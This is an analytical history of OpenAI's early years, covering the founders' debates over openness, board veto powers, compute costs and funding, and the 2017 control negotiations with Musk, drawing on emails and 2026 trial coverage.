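
This was a more serious safeguard than anything in the June email, because it gave the directors a legal power and gave the researchers warning of it. But the rule covered only release, so it let OpenAI build a dangerous system and run it privately without asking the board. If the board refused consent, OpenAI would be the only organisation with the technology, which is roughly what the founders had started it to prevent. The board could also vote only after somebody had noticed that a technology was dangerous, and Altman didn't say who would be responsible for that.

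The actual arrangements were smaller than either plan. OpenAI had four founding directors when it applied for tax exemption in 2016, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. During the research team's public Q&A on Reddit that January, a reader asked whether OpenAI would have an ethics committee. Sutskever replied that it was starting with "a seed committee of Elon Musk and Sam Altman" and would build this out over time, as Futurism reports. An ethics committee has a different job from a board, but seven months after Altman proposed five people for the hard cases, the only ethics advisers OpenAI had named were its two co-chairs.

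### Drafting the launch text

Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs on the morning of 8 December 2015. Musk wanted to spread AI technology "as an extension of all individual human wills", so that it would evolve "toward the future desired by the sum of humanity". About an hour later, Altman sent back a version that kept the reference to individual wills and the promise to spread the technology. He cut the reference to the sum of humanity, which was the only phrase in either draft that suggested humanity should choose its own future.

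It was probably a good cut. "Individual human wills" implies that an AI should work like a tool and do what its user wants, so that no central machine or committee has to decide what is good for everybody. This is attractive because people disagree about what is good. But their wills also conflict, and someone who can afford a thousand times more computers can extend his will much further. Combining individual wills into the will of humanity requires voting or some other way of settling disagreements, and Musk didn't propose one.

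In the published announcement, Brockman and Sutskever weakened the commitment again. Both drafts described OpenAI as "disseminating" AI technology or aiming to. In the final text they stated a belief about how widely AI should be distributed but left open whether OpenAI would distribute it. They said researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. They didn't mention a board that could stop a release. A day before a pay raise, they also replaced a warning about low pay with one about difficult work.

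On OpenAI's website today, the key sentence ends with AI being "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The copy in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), posted on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, ends "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) took the same longer wording from OpenAI's website a day later. So the founders included a safety limit, and somebody later removed it. It is unfair to them to quote today's page as evidence that they promised unlimited distribution.

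Altman was much less careful in speech. In a launch interview he and Musk gave to the journalist Steven Levy, he said OpenAI's work would be "open source and useable by everyone" and that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Three weeks earlier, he had proposed a bylaw under which some of the work might not be made available to everyone.

Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil", and Musk said they had debated that quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good, so many AIs working for many people would contain the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could contain a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. This is the best argument the founders gave for spreading the technology itself. It works only if the AIs are roughly equal in power, defence is about as easy as attack, and the AIs do what their owners tell them.

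Publishing code doesn't make AIs equally powerful. Lawrence, in *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing*, argued in December 2015 that open algorithms were only a first step, because AI systems learn from data. OpenAI's Andrej Karpathy told Reddit readers that computing power, data and algorithms all limited progress. Papers and code give people the algorithms. His colleague Wojciech Zaremba said OpenAI would mostly use public datasets, and would ask companies to release anonymised versions of any private ones it came to rely on. But OpenAI couldn't give everybody the computing power.

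### The essay and the reply

Musk received the objection to open-sourcing on 2 January 2016. Lawyers blacked out the sender's name in the court exhibit, but Hayden Field of The Verge has identified him as Hassabis. The sender asked for Musk's counter-arguments and linked to *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex.

Alexander imagined two researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and skips the tests, so he would win a fair race. The traditional hope was that the race wouldn't be fair, because the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his results online, Dr. Amoral, or anyone else as careless, can download them and switch on the machine while Dr. Good is still testing.

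This argument holds only if AI is hard to control and there is a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. Alexander's example was an AI as smart as a cow on 1 January that has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He accepted that if progress is slow and control is easy, there will be many AIs of similar strength and OpenAI's plan makes good sense. But in a hard takeoff there is no point in giving everyone an AI, because soon nobody "has" the AIs.

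He also thought the founders exaggerated the danger of monopoly. People once feared that Microsoft would control computing, but Apple and Google later overtook it. He thought a government would probably step in before a company grew powerful enough to threaten it. He conceded that in a hard takeoff, an obedient AI might make its owner stronger than the US military before anyone could respond, but he saw this as another reason not to publish, because people with bad intentions could read the work too.

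Musk forwarded the message to the other three, and Sutskever answered within 48 minutes, without disputing the essay. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build unsafe AI. As AI got closer, it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

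Sutskever's argument depends on two conditions, but he states its conclusion unconditionally. He could have fixed this with a good argument that he didn't make: nobody knows in advance how fast a takeoff will be and nobody can unpublish a paper, so a careful laboratory should stop publishing early.

He also replaced the careless Dr. Amoral with a crook. Keeping research secret protects it from a crook, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from rushing, and even a well-meaning laboratory can be careless when it rushes.

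The condition about hardware also matters. Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander three months later in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, pointing to the scale of computing resources that the first human-level AI would require. If the requirement is large, most careless people can't do much with a download. The organisations that could were mainly governments and big companies, and Google was one of the best equipped. On Sutskever's own reasoning, then, publishing everything would especially help the company the founders were trying to beat.

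He did want to keep publishing for now. He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

### Recruitment and "Yup"

When OpenAI (2024) released this exchange to answer Musk's first lawsuit, the main text of its post quoted Sutskever but stopped just before his remark about recruitment. OpenAI also attached the full email, where reporters found the remark. Gizmodo concluded that the word "open" had never meant open source and that releasing early work was "just a recruiting tactic", and CMSWire called it mostly a recruiting ploy.

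These readings go a little too far. Recruitment is the only reason Sutskever gives for openness in the email, but he wrote the email in under an hour, in reply to an essay about danger, and he wasn't listing every benefit of openness. Researchers build their careers on published papers, so a laboratory that let them publish would attract them whether or not its founders also believed in openness. The email does show that Sutskever regarded openness as a temporary strategy, and that the principle he meant to keep was sharing the benefits.

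Fortune (2024) took Musk's "Yup" to mean that he had approved of OpenAI not building open-source software for AGI. OpenAI's lawyer Savitt questioned Musk about the email on the witness stand on 30 April 2026, then asked whether xAI had made its own advanced versions of Grok open source. "No, but it will," Musk said, according to AIChief's *An "ongoing conversation" around open source*, a repost of The Verge's live coverage. The "Yup" is good evidence that in January 2016 Musk did not object to OpenAI becoming less open for safety's sake.

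It is weaker evidence about Musk's later accusation, reported by PBS, that OpenAI had broken a promise to keep its code public and was walling it off "for private gains". Sutskever's reason for secrecy was that an unscrupulous person might build something unsafe. Someone can accept secrecy for that reason and still object to secrecy that protects a product from competitors. OpenAI's best reply is that Sutskever's "totally OK" didn't exclude commercial secrecy, and Musk didn't ask him to exclude it.

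### What the public heard

There is a fair case that the founders misled people. Altman made Levy a categorical promise after proposing a rule that contradicted it. The announcement encouraged publication but left out the board's veto. According to ABC News, OpenAI told the US tax authority later in 2016 that regularly sharing research "with the general public is central to the mission of OpenAI", and that it would share its software under open-source licences. The mission statement in its first tax return included the sentence "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that this sentence was gone from the return for 2018. A researcher or donor who relied on these documents had no reason to suspect that the research director thought it fine not to share the science.

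Savitt told the jury there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That may be true of promises to Musk, but Altman had promised the public something very close to it in an interview in which Musk also took part.

However, the founders disclosed the main caveat early and repeatedly. The launch text included the word "safely". In the Reddit session, Sutskever defined "Open" publicly almost as he had in his email to Musk a week earlier, saying that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI as much as possible. He said that if OpenAI made a discovery that made it easy to build something malicious, it would be "extremely thoughtful about how to distribute the result". Another reader asked what would happen if openness and safety conflicted. Brockman answered that the mission was fixed and everything else was a tactic,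 and that "we'll prioritize safety given an irreconcilable conflict". He also said OpenAI might write proprietary code for a company, as a very rare exception.

In March a fact-checker from the magazine Wired sent questions to Brockman, who asked Musk to look over two of his answers. In the first, Brockman said that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology", though OpenAI would still give away "all the benefits of all of our research". In the second, he repeated Altman's argument that many agents of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check, and added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. Musk replied "Sounds good". On an early "About" page, from when it had a staff of 60, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but said it expected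 to have formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

The second reading is closer to the truth where dangerous technology is concerned. By the middle of January 2016, the founders had said on Reddit that OpenAI might hold some of it back, and they would hardly have volunteered this to a forum full of machine learning researchers if they had wanted to hide it. Far more people will have seen the name and the launch coverage, though, and what Altman told Levy was wrong as a description of the plan.

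A smaller gap remains between the public and private statements. Sutskever and Brockman said publicly that secrecy might become necessary if a particular danger turned up, but Sutskever privately expected OpenAI to become less open as a matter of course when it got closer to AI. In the meantime, he valued openness for the people it would attract. A researcher choosing between OpenAI and Google in 2016 would have wanted to know this, because the freedom to publish was part of what OpenAI offered.

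## Computing power and the search for billions

By 2017, OpenAI's experiments were getting expensive. On 12 June, Sutskever sent Musk the first of a series of regular updates, which OpenAI published in December 2024. He began with "compute", the founders' word for processing power. A laboratory can use a cluster of machines to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly. Sutskever thought 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Until recently, by his account, Google's big clusters had let it run more experiments than a university but not larger ones, so a university could keep up. Now researchers could join hundreds of GPUs, the graphics chips used to train AI, and run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. To stay competitive, a laboratory needed a cluster at least ten to a hundred times larger than before.

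His example was OpenAI's *Dota 2* program. Each experiment on the one-against-one version of the game used more than a thousand processor cores, and the full five-a-side version would need experiments at least ten times larger. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk answered the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

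A month later, in an email headed "The business of building AGI", Sutskever applied the argument to AGI. He wrote that neural networks, which learn from examples and are among the oldest ideas in the field, had been right all along but had needed modern hardware to work. Breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He thought the reason was psychological: researchers lose track of longer experiments, and when an experiment is shorter they use a bigger model. The speed of the computers therefore limited which breakthroughs were possible. He believed the field still lacked several key ideas, but that researchers would find them given enough hardware, just as physicists would understand the universe given a big enough particle accelerator.

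The last step of the argument is the weakest. Slow computers may explain why earlier attempts failed, but that doesn't show that fast ones are enough, and Sutskever's evidence for the change was five years of progress. He had also changed his mind since February 2016, when he told Musk that massive clusters were worth having but "play a less important role" than ideas. Later progress has supported the argument, however, because OpenAI got from its early language models to ChatGPT in large part by training bigger networks on more data.

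Sutskever also estimated what the competition had.

| Laboratory | GPUs in July 2017, by OpenAI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory | About 100,000 |
| Facebook | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| DeepMind | 50 per researcher, plus 5,000 rented from Google Brain for AlphaGo |
| OpenAI | 600; Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible |

On these figures, Google Brain had an overwhelming lead in hardware, and DeepMind, the laboratory that deeply worried Musk, had to rent hardware from it.

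Going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run them for the next year. That is under $3,000 per added GPU, and at that price even Google Brain's 100,000 GPUs would have cost less than $300 million. The forecast of billions came from Sutskever, who wrote that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially each year, but that "AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

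He gave no growth rate and didn't show how he reached the total. Starting from $12 million a year, OpenAI's total purchases would pass $10 billion in the fourth year if annual purchases grew tenfold each year, and in the tenth year if they doubled. Depending on the rate, the founders might have needed a very rich backer almost at once or not for most of a decade.

Stargate, the data centre programme that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, is planned to cost $500 billion over four years, fifty times Sutskever's ceiling. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Stargate also pays for buildings and for running AI for hundreds of millions of users, and Sutskever was counting on AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. Still, he was planning for a sum that a few very rich people could raise together, which would no longer be enough to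 compete at the front of the field.

### Why the money brought control with it

Sutskever wanted OpenAI to go beyond catching up and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the chips of Cerebras, a startup whose design he thought far ahead of Google's. With enough funding, he wrote, OpenAI would have "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Nineteen months earlier, he had signed an announcement that promised free collaboration. Keeping the best chips to itself seems hard to reconcile with a laboratory spreading the power of AI as evenly as possible.

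The next day Brockman discussed a merger with Cerebras with Musk, and by Brockman's account the conversation "turned into talking about structure". This was almost unavoidable, because OpenAI was a nonprofit and had no shares with which to buy a company. If it created shares, somebody would own most of them, and shares usually carry votes. A large company that supplied the computers could switch them off, and a government that paid for them could give orders. Very few people or institutions had billions to spend, and each was likely to want some say in return. The founders could no longer avoid choosing who would have power over OpenAI by staying small.

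### Donations

In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) put its charitable income from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million. Brockman estimated in his journal in November 2017 that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, an upper limit that exceeds what donors gave over those five years. The comparison is a little unfair because donors had less reason to give once OpenAI could take investments in 2019, but donations would plainly never have reached $10 billion.

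They might have been enough for a while, though. Brockman also wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". This doesn't fit very well with OpenAI's March 2024 statement that the founders had understood from early 2017 that they needed "billions of dollars per year". Sutskever gave $10 billion as a total for hardware in an email of July 2017, and the demand for billions every year comes from Musk's message of December 2018.

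Donors had no formal power over OpenAI. Musk's position was even weaker than most donors', because according to OpenAI's motion he gave his cash to YC and to donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and can advise on where the money goes, but the fund doesn't have to follow the advice. OpenAI argued that Musk had given up legal control of the money before it reached OpenAI.

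In practice, Musk's donations gave him a great deal of power and made OpenAI much less independent than its charter suggested. *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), his filing in the federal case, puts them at over $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017. When the talks over a for-profit went badly, he withheld his money, and Reid Hoffman had to cover salaries and running costs.

The founders disagreed about how much more they could raise. Zilis told Musk on 22 September 2017 that Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Musk was more pessimistic. Brockman's notes of a meeting that autumn, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record him complaining that he hadn't expected to provide 70 percent of the cash, and that he had worked hard on Gates, who didn't even stop by the office.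 He said donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion, whereas he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week. He was probably right about donors, since Brockman reported in January 2018 that people were willing to donate but that there was a "very large appetite for investments".

In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing power for $10 million over three years, on condition that OpenAI help promote Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the offer made him feel "nauseous". He wanted Microsoft to donate spare computing time with no contract, so that either side could end the arrangement whenever it liked. Altman replied that the team wanted more certainty. Microsoft dropped the marketing condition, and Musk accepted the deal. His version would have kept OpenAI free of obligations, but OpenAI couldn't have planned year-long research on computers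 that Microsoft could withdraw at any time.

### A company first, and then the government

On 21 July 2017 Musk forwarded a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", he wrote, and this was perhaps "another reason to change course". It was a good reason for tighter security, but it is less clear why it was a reason to change OpenAI's legal form, since a spy can rob a company as easily as a charity. Brockman agreed completely and set out a path in three stages:

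1. A nonprofit doing AI research, through the end of 2017.
2. A for-profit company doing AI research and building hardware, from 2018.
3. A "government project", with the date given as "when: ??".

The final stage, government control, would have solved the funding problem, because a large state can spend $10 billion without needing a return. An elected government also answers to more people than any board Altman had proposed. But this stage would have given AGI to an organisation with an army, and Brockman didn't explain who would restrain it or which government he meant, though he presumably meant the American one. Musk didn't address the idea in his reply, but said he had "a tentative game plan" of his own to discuss. Nobody returns to the government stage in the published emails, although Altman's first pitch to Musk had used the Manhattan Project as its model.

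On 11 August OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best players at one-against-one *Dota 2*. That night Musk told the others that it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI" and called the victory "the triggering event". The victory supported Sutskever's argument, although it came in a reduced version of a video game and players had still been able to beat the program a month earlier by playing strangely. Sutskever had reported in June that adding more computers improved the program's performance, and within two months it went from promising to better than the professionals. He had also told Musk that OpenAI's funding needs would grow in step with its results, so an impressive result made it a natural time to ask for money.

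The company would have sold shares to investors and kept the nonprofit "in some form", in Musk's words on a September call. Sutskever disliked an ordinary company because it would not be "beholden" to the mission, and they settled on a public benefit corporation. According to Zilis's notes of 28 August, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start because they thought the data centre alone would cost that. She suggested $200 million to $1 billion.

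Musk wanted most of the shares in this company, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, which would have given him power over it, at least at first. The talks collapsed over those terms on 20 September, before anyone had raised any money. A few weeks later, by OpenAI's account, Musk called this a happy accident, because the company he had wanted to run could never have found enough funding.

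### A digital coin

In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, or ICO, in which an organisation creates digital tokens and sells them to the public. Zilis later described the plan as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", which suggests that a token would have been a claim on future computing power. OpenAI says the founders aimed to raise $10 billion, the full amount of Sutskever's estimate, and that the plan involved a for-profit subsidiary.

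Selling tokens would have been attractive after the September quarrel because token buyers don't usually get a vote, so the founders could have taken the money and kept control. But the buyers would have had a strong interest in anything that raised the price, including rumours that AGI was near. OpenAI would have had thousands of impatient backers with little legal protection if it failed.

Altman warned Musk on 21 January that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns about the ICO and possible unintended effects in the future", but didn't say what they were. He planned to consult the whole staff in confidence the next day because he thought their agreement was important. Musk answered "Absolutely". Ten days later Musk wrote that he would not support the ICO and that it would cause "a massive loss of credibility for OpenAI and everyone associated with the ICO". Brockman replied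 that the others had been coming to the same view.

In his complaint, Musk calls the sale a "scam-worthy" proposal of Altman's and says that he shot it down. OpenAI says he first agreed to it in mid-January and told the others they had solved the long-term funding problem. Musk did refuse in writing, but Altman's warning reads like an update on a plan Musk already knew about, and Musk didn't object in his one-word reply. He may well have supported the idea and then changed his mind. Either way, Altman and Brockman were already losing interest when he refused.

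### Tesla as the "cash cow"

In the autumn of 2017, Musk had also suggested that Tesla absorb OpenAI. OpenAI says he offered an immediate budget of $1 billion that would rise exponentially. Zilis testified that Musk also considered offering Altman a seat on Tesla's board, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026).

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had hired away to Tesla in 2017, made the fullest argument for the plan. On 31 January 2018 he wrote to Musk that computing power would be necessary for AGI and might even be sufficient. DeepMind's operating costs had been about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing, and Google's parent company could easily afford that from a profit of about $20 billion. He argued that OpenAI was "burning cash" and couldn't compete on that scale. If it kept publishing its research, it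 might be helping Google for free, because Google could copy any advance and apply it with far more computers.

Karpathy considered turning OpenAI into a standalone business, but thought that building a product would distract it from research and that investors might push it in the wrong direction. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would be its "cash cow". Tesla already had a mass-market car with a computer and a permanent internet connection. Under his plan, OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla finish a full self-driving system in two to three years, Tesla would sell many more cars, and the revenue would pay for AI research. He could see no other way to raise money on Google's scale within a decade.

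Musk forwarded Karpathy's email to Sutskever and Brockman before 4 a.m. the next day. He wrote that Karpathy was "exactly right" and that no path except Tesla "could even hope to hold a candle to Google". He still thought Tesla's chance of becoming a counterweight was small, though not zero.

Karpathy was right that OpenAI needed a much richer partner and that open research helped whoever had the most hardware. He was too optimistic about self-driving cars, which Tesla had not perfected by early 2021. His conclusion also suited his employer, which would have gained a team of first-rate researchers for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. OpenAI says that Sutskever, Brockman and others had already spent significant time in 2017 helping fix Autopilot at Musk's request.

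If Tesla had absorbed OpenAI, Musk would have controlled it as Tesla's chief executive, checked only by Tesla's board and shareholders. The other founders had just refused him control of a company with a public purpose in its charter, and Tesla had no such purpose in its charter. The staff also didn't want to work at Tesla. Brockman wrote in November that he and Sutskever would have preferred a public benefit corporation, "but we prefer the non-profit to tesla".

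Musk's complaint understates his interest in the idea when it says he "briefly toyed" with it as a way to solve OpenAI's cash problems while keeping the organization in good hands. According to OpenAI, he had been pressing the idea for months, and on 1 February 2018 he called it the only path.

### Musk leaves

A few hours before Karpathy's "cash cow" email, Musk sent the others his most famous warning, that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that without dramatic action everyone else would be "consigned to irrelevance". He was forwarding a chart that Karpathy had sent him of the papers submitted to a major AI conference, on which Google led with 83, far ahead of any university. The chart was poor evidence for the warning. Karpathy himself called it an imperfect measure, and Brockman pointed out that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers.

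OpenAI's summary of the message is wrong in one respect. A heading in its December 2024 post says Musk predicted certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla", but that day he named two possible paths, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "perhaps both simultaneously". He did not narrow them to Tesla until the next morning, after reading Karpathy.

He also said he would stay only if the others fixed things and he became much more involved. Otherwise, he would "drop to near zero and publicly reduce my association". On 20 February he said goodbye to the staff. Both sides' court filings date his resignation from the board to the following day, although in late March Zilis was still reminding him to send the one-line email that would make it official.

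OpenAI says Musk left because he could not have control. Its countersuit (2025) says the other founders refused to give him the company or let Tesla absorb it, "so Musk quit". Altman testified that the founders thought no single person should control AGI. He also said Musk's departure raised morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). In its January 2026 post, OpenAI also says Musk left because he had decided that OpenAI couldn't raise enough money and that he would build AGI at Tesla instead.

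Musk testified that he began to lose faith in the other founders in 2017, when they went back on terms they had agreed. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying that they wanted a for-profit with "as much shareholder ownership as possible". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026) reports that he told the jury he had been "a fool" who gave them free funding for a startup. In his complaint, Musk stresses that he kept contributing until September 2020. When he left OpenAI's board, the stated reason was a conflict of interest with Tesla, which was also developing AI (Legum, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, 2026).

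The conflict with Tesla was real, but Musk had largely created it. He had already hired one of OpenAI's best researchers for Tesla, and he told the staff as he left that he would pursue advanced AI there. His account of lost trust fits the angry emails of September 2017 better than it fits his departure, because he stayed for another five months and spent part of that time trying to bring the same people into Tesla.

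OpenAI's first explanation is too simple for the same reason. The others refused Musk control in September, but he didn't leave then. Over the winter he lost hope in every plan for raising the money except putting OpenAI inside his own company, which the others wouldn't accept. Control and money were hard to separate by then, and probably both drove him out.

### Capped returns

Altman was already working on the plan that succeeded. On 31 January, before Musk left, Brockman told him that Altman was designing "a fundraising structure that does not rely on a public offering". Zilis outlined it to Musk on 25 March. Four or five large companies would invest, and if OpenAI reached some form of profitable AGI, their returns would be capped at 50 times their investment. The companies seemed willing to invest just for access to the technology. A month later Zilis wrote that Altman wanted to raise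 a first round within four to six weeks, probably mostly from Hoffman.

When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, it limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds. Nobody explains in the published emails why the limit had doubled in a year.

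A cap that high has no effect unless the company succeeds more than almost any company ever has. Below the cap, investors have the usual reasons to want profit. Altman's design made sense only for people who seriously expected AGI, because only AGI was likely to produce returns above the cap, which would go to the nonprofit.

The cap limited what investors could earn, and OpenAI relied on other rules to limit what they could decide. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did couldn't vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. On paper, this let investors supply billions without getting control, which no other plan had done.

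In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. They had founded OpenAI so that Google wouldn't win the race to AGI, but it had been running on Google's machines. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, and according to Musk's complaint it also gained the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power. An exclusive supplier has influence even without a board seat. Musk replied "Sounds good" to Altman's news, although he had seen this danger in 2016, when he wanted to be free to leave Microsoft at any time.

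### What Musk predicted and what happened

Nine days after that reply, on 26 December 2018, Musk wrote that the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources is 0%. Not 1%." He added that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He ended by saying he really hoped he was wrong.

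As a forecast that OpenAI would fail, this was badly wrong. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by the time of the trial its valuation was approaching $1 trillion. Musk conceded in court that his company xAI had a smaller market share, according to The Star's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026).

But Musk's prediction applied only if OpenAI's resources didn't change dramatically, and they did. OpenAI set up its capped-profit company less than three months after his message, and Microsoft invested its first $1 billion four months after that. Musk can fairly say that he never predicted what would happen if OpenAI found the money. Still, OpenAI caught up with Google on much less than he thought necessary. He wanted billions every year, starting immediately. OpenAI got $1 billion in 2019, and Microsoft's $10 billion came only in 2023,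 after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous.

Musk's February 2018 claim about Tesla had no such condition. OpenAI became a serious competitor to Google without Tesla, by attaching itself to another large company, Microsoft. Karpathy had considered and rejected that kind of arrangement with companies such as Apple or Amazon because he thought the cultures wouldn't fit. Musk also built his own competitor, xAI, outside Tesla when he started it in 2023.

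## The control terms of August and September 2017

By mid-August 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a company that could sell shares to pay for AGI. They spent almost six weeks arguing about who would control the company. Musk offered to host a discussion of the "next step" at a "haunted mansion" he had just bought near San Francisco, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of the trial exhibits. Nobody seriously disputed that Musk would start with more power than the others, but the founders disagreed about how much more and whether anyone could make him give it up.

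### Four kinds of control

Someone who wants to control a company can seek a majority of its shares, the right to appoint its directors, the post of chief executive, or a veto, and different people can hold each of these. The founders bargained over all of them at once, so their messages are hard to follow without some knowledge of company law.

Majority equity means owning more than half of the shares, which normally lets the owner elect every director and receive most of any profit. But a company's charter can reserve board seats for particular groups of shareholders, so someone could own 60 percent of the company and choose only a few of its directors. The majority owner would still have the decisive vote on matters put to shareholders, such as a merger, though the board usually has to propose them first.

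The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and decides whether to issue new shares. A person who can appoint most of the directors therefore controls the company even with a small shareholding, as long as those directors vote as that person wants. Directors have a legal duty to the company, but those who displease the person who appointed them rarely stay on the board for long.

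The chief executive runs the company day to day and usually knows much more about it than the directors do. In a laboratory close to AGI, running the company would include directing the people who operate the system. The board can dismiss the chief executive, so the post alone doesn't give lasting control.

A veto only lets its holder block decisions, so it is very useful to someone who is already in charge and wants to stay there, but not much use to an outsider who wants change.

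### Zilis's seven questions

Brockman and Sutskever talked the plan over with Zilis on the last weekend of August. She sent Musk her notes at a minute past midnight on Monday the 28th, and stressed that she was reporting their views and not arguing for them. She listed seven unanswered questions:

1. Did Musk require absolute control in the short term, or could everyone else together overrule him?
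2. How long would his control last, and how would it end?
3. How much time would he spend on the company: an hour a week, ten hours, or something in between?
4. What would he do with the time? Brockman and Sutskever were confident about software but not about hardware, and hoped he would help there.
5. How should his control depend on his time? They would accept more of both or less of both, but not more control for less time.
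6. How should they divide the shares?
7. How much money should they raise at the start?

The only condition they called non-negotiable was an "ironclad" guarantee that no single person would hold absolute power over AGI if the company created it. They would let Musk wait two to three years before sharing power, provided that the company then distributed it whatever had happened to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman in the meantime. The proviso was sensible because, if the three of them were the only check on Musk, he could escape it by staying at the company longer than they did.

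The time limit also fitted their beliefs about the technology. Sutskever had guessed in July that computers would not be fast enough for AGI for at least four years, so Musk's control would have expired before it mattered most. If AGI had come in two years instead, the limit would have given no protection.

How to divide the shares was the least settled question. Brockman was inclined to split them equally. Zilis told Musk that she disagreed, and that Brockman was willing to hear other views. Brockman had pointed out that Sutskever had in effect already contributed millions by giving up his earnings at Google. Brockman and Sutskever both thought the employee share pool was too small.

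Zilis ended with the terms she thought would satisfy Brockman and Sutskever. Musk could have "near full control" if he worked five to ten hours a week, though a group larger than the three co-founders could overrule him in extreme cases. After two or three years, he would drop to minority control. Brockman and Sutskever would each get slightly more than a tenth of Musk's stake. These terms were generous to someone already running Tesla and SpaceX. Brockman and Sutskever worried that if he spent too little time on the company, he wouldn't know enough to make the right decisions, and five to ten hours a week seems unlikely to have resolved that concern.

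Musk replied seven minutes later without answering any of the seven questions. He called the message "very annoying", said he had had enough, and asked Zilis to "encourage them to go start a company". But he kept negotiating, and two weeks later he told Sutskever that he had "a really good feeling about this". Brockman and Sutskever could reasonably have concluded that Musk sometimes announced the end of a negotiation out of irritation, without meaning it.

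Musk was also withholding money from OpenAI while the founders negotiated over a new company. Later that August, The Verge reports, his wealth manager Jared Birchall wrote to him that he had "held off" on the usual quarterly donation of $5 million to OpenAI, and asked whether to keep withholding it. Musk said yes. The exchange doesn't show whether the other founders knew.

### Shares and seats

The next recorded proposal appears in text messages between Brockman and Zilis on the evening of 4 September, which OpenAI published in its December 2024 post. One of them understood it to mean that Musk would always get three board seats or 25 percent of the seats, whichever was larger, and that the board would hold all the power. Three is the larger number on any board of fewer than twelve. On a board of seven, the other four directors could have outvoted Musk's three votes.

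The same person then asked what power the shares would have. If fixed groups choose the directors, a larger shareholding brings more money but no more board seats. The other person replied that the real issue was when the company would switch to a "traditional board", if it ever did. Shareholders elect all the directors on a traditional board, and Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60". A majority stake might therefore have added little to his control at first, but let him choose every director after such a switch.

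OpenAI attributes the remark about 50 to 60 percent to Zilis, almost certainly correctly, though one transcription circulating online gives it to Brockman. A few lines earlier, the same person referred to "your overrule provision". In her August notes, Zilis credits the idea of overruling Musk to Brockman and Sutskever, which suggests that the message was addressed to Brockman. Zilis's job also included reporting how Musk had sounded. The figure therefore comes from Musk's own go-between, who had little reason to exaggerate it to the other side. Musk has since confirmed the substance by testifying that he initially sought a majority.

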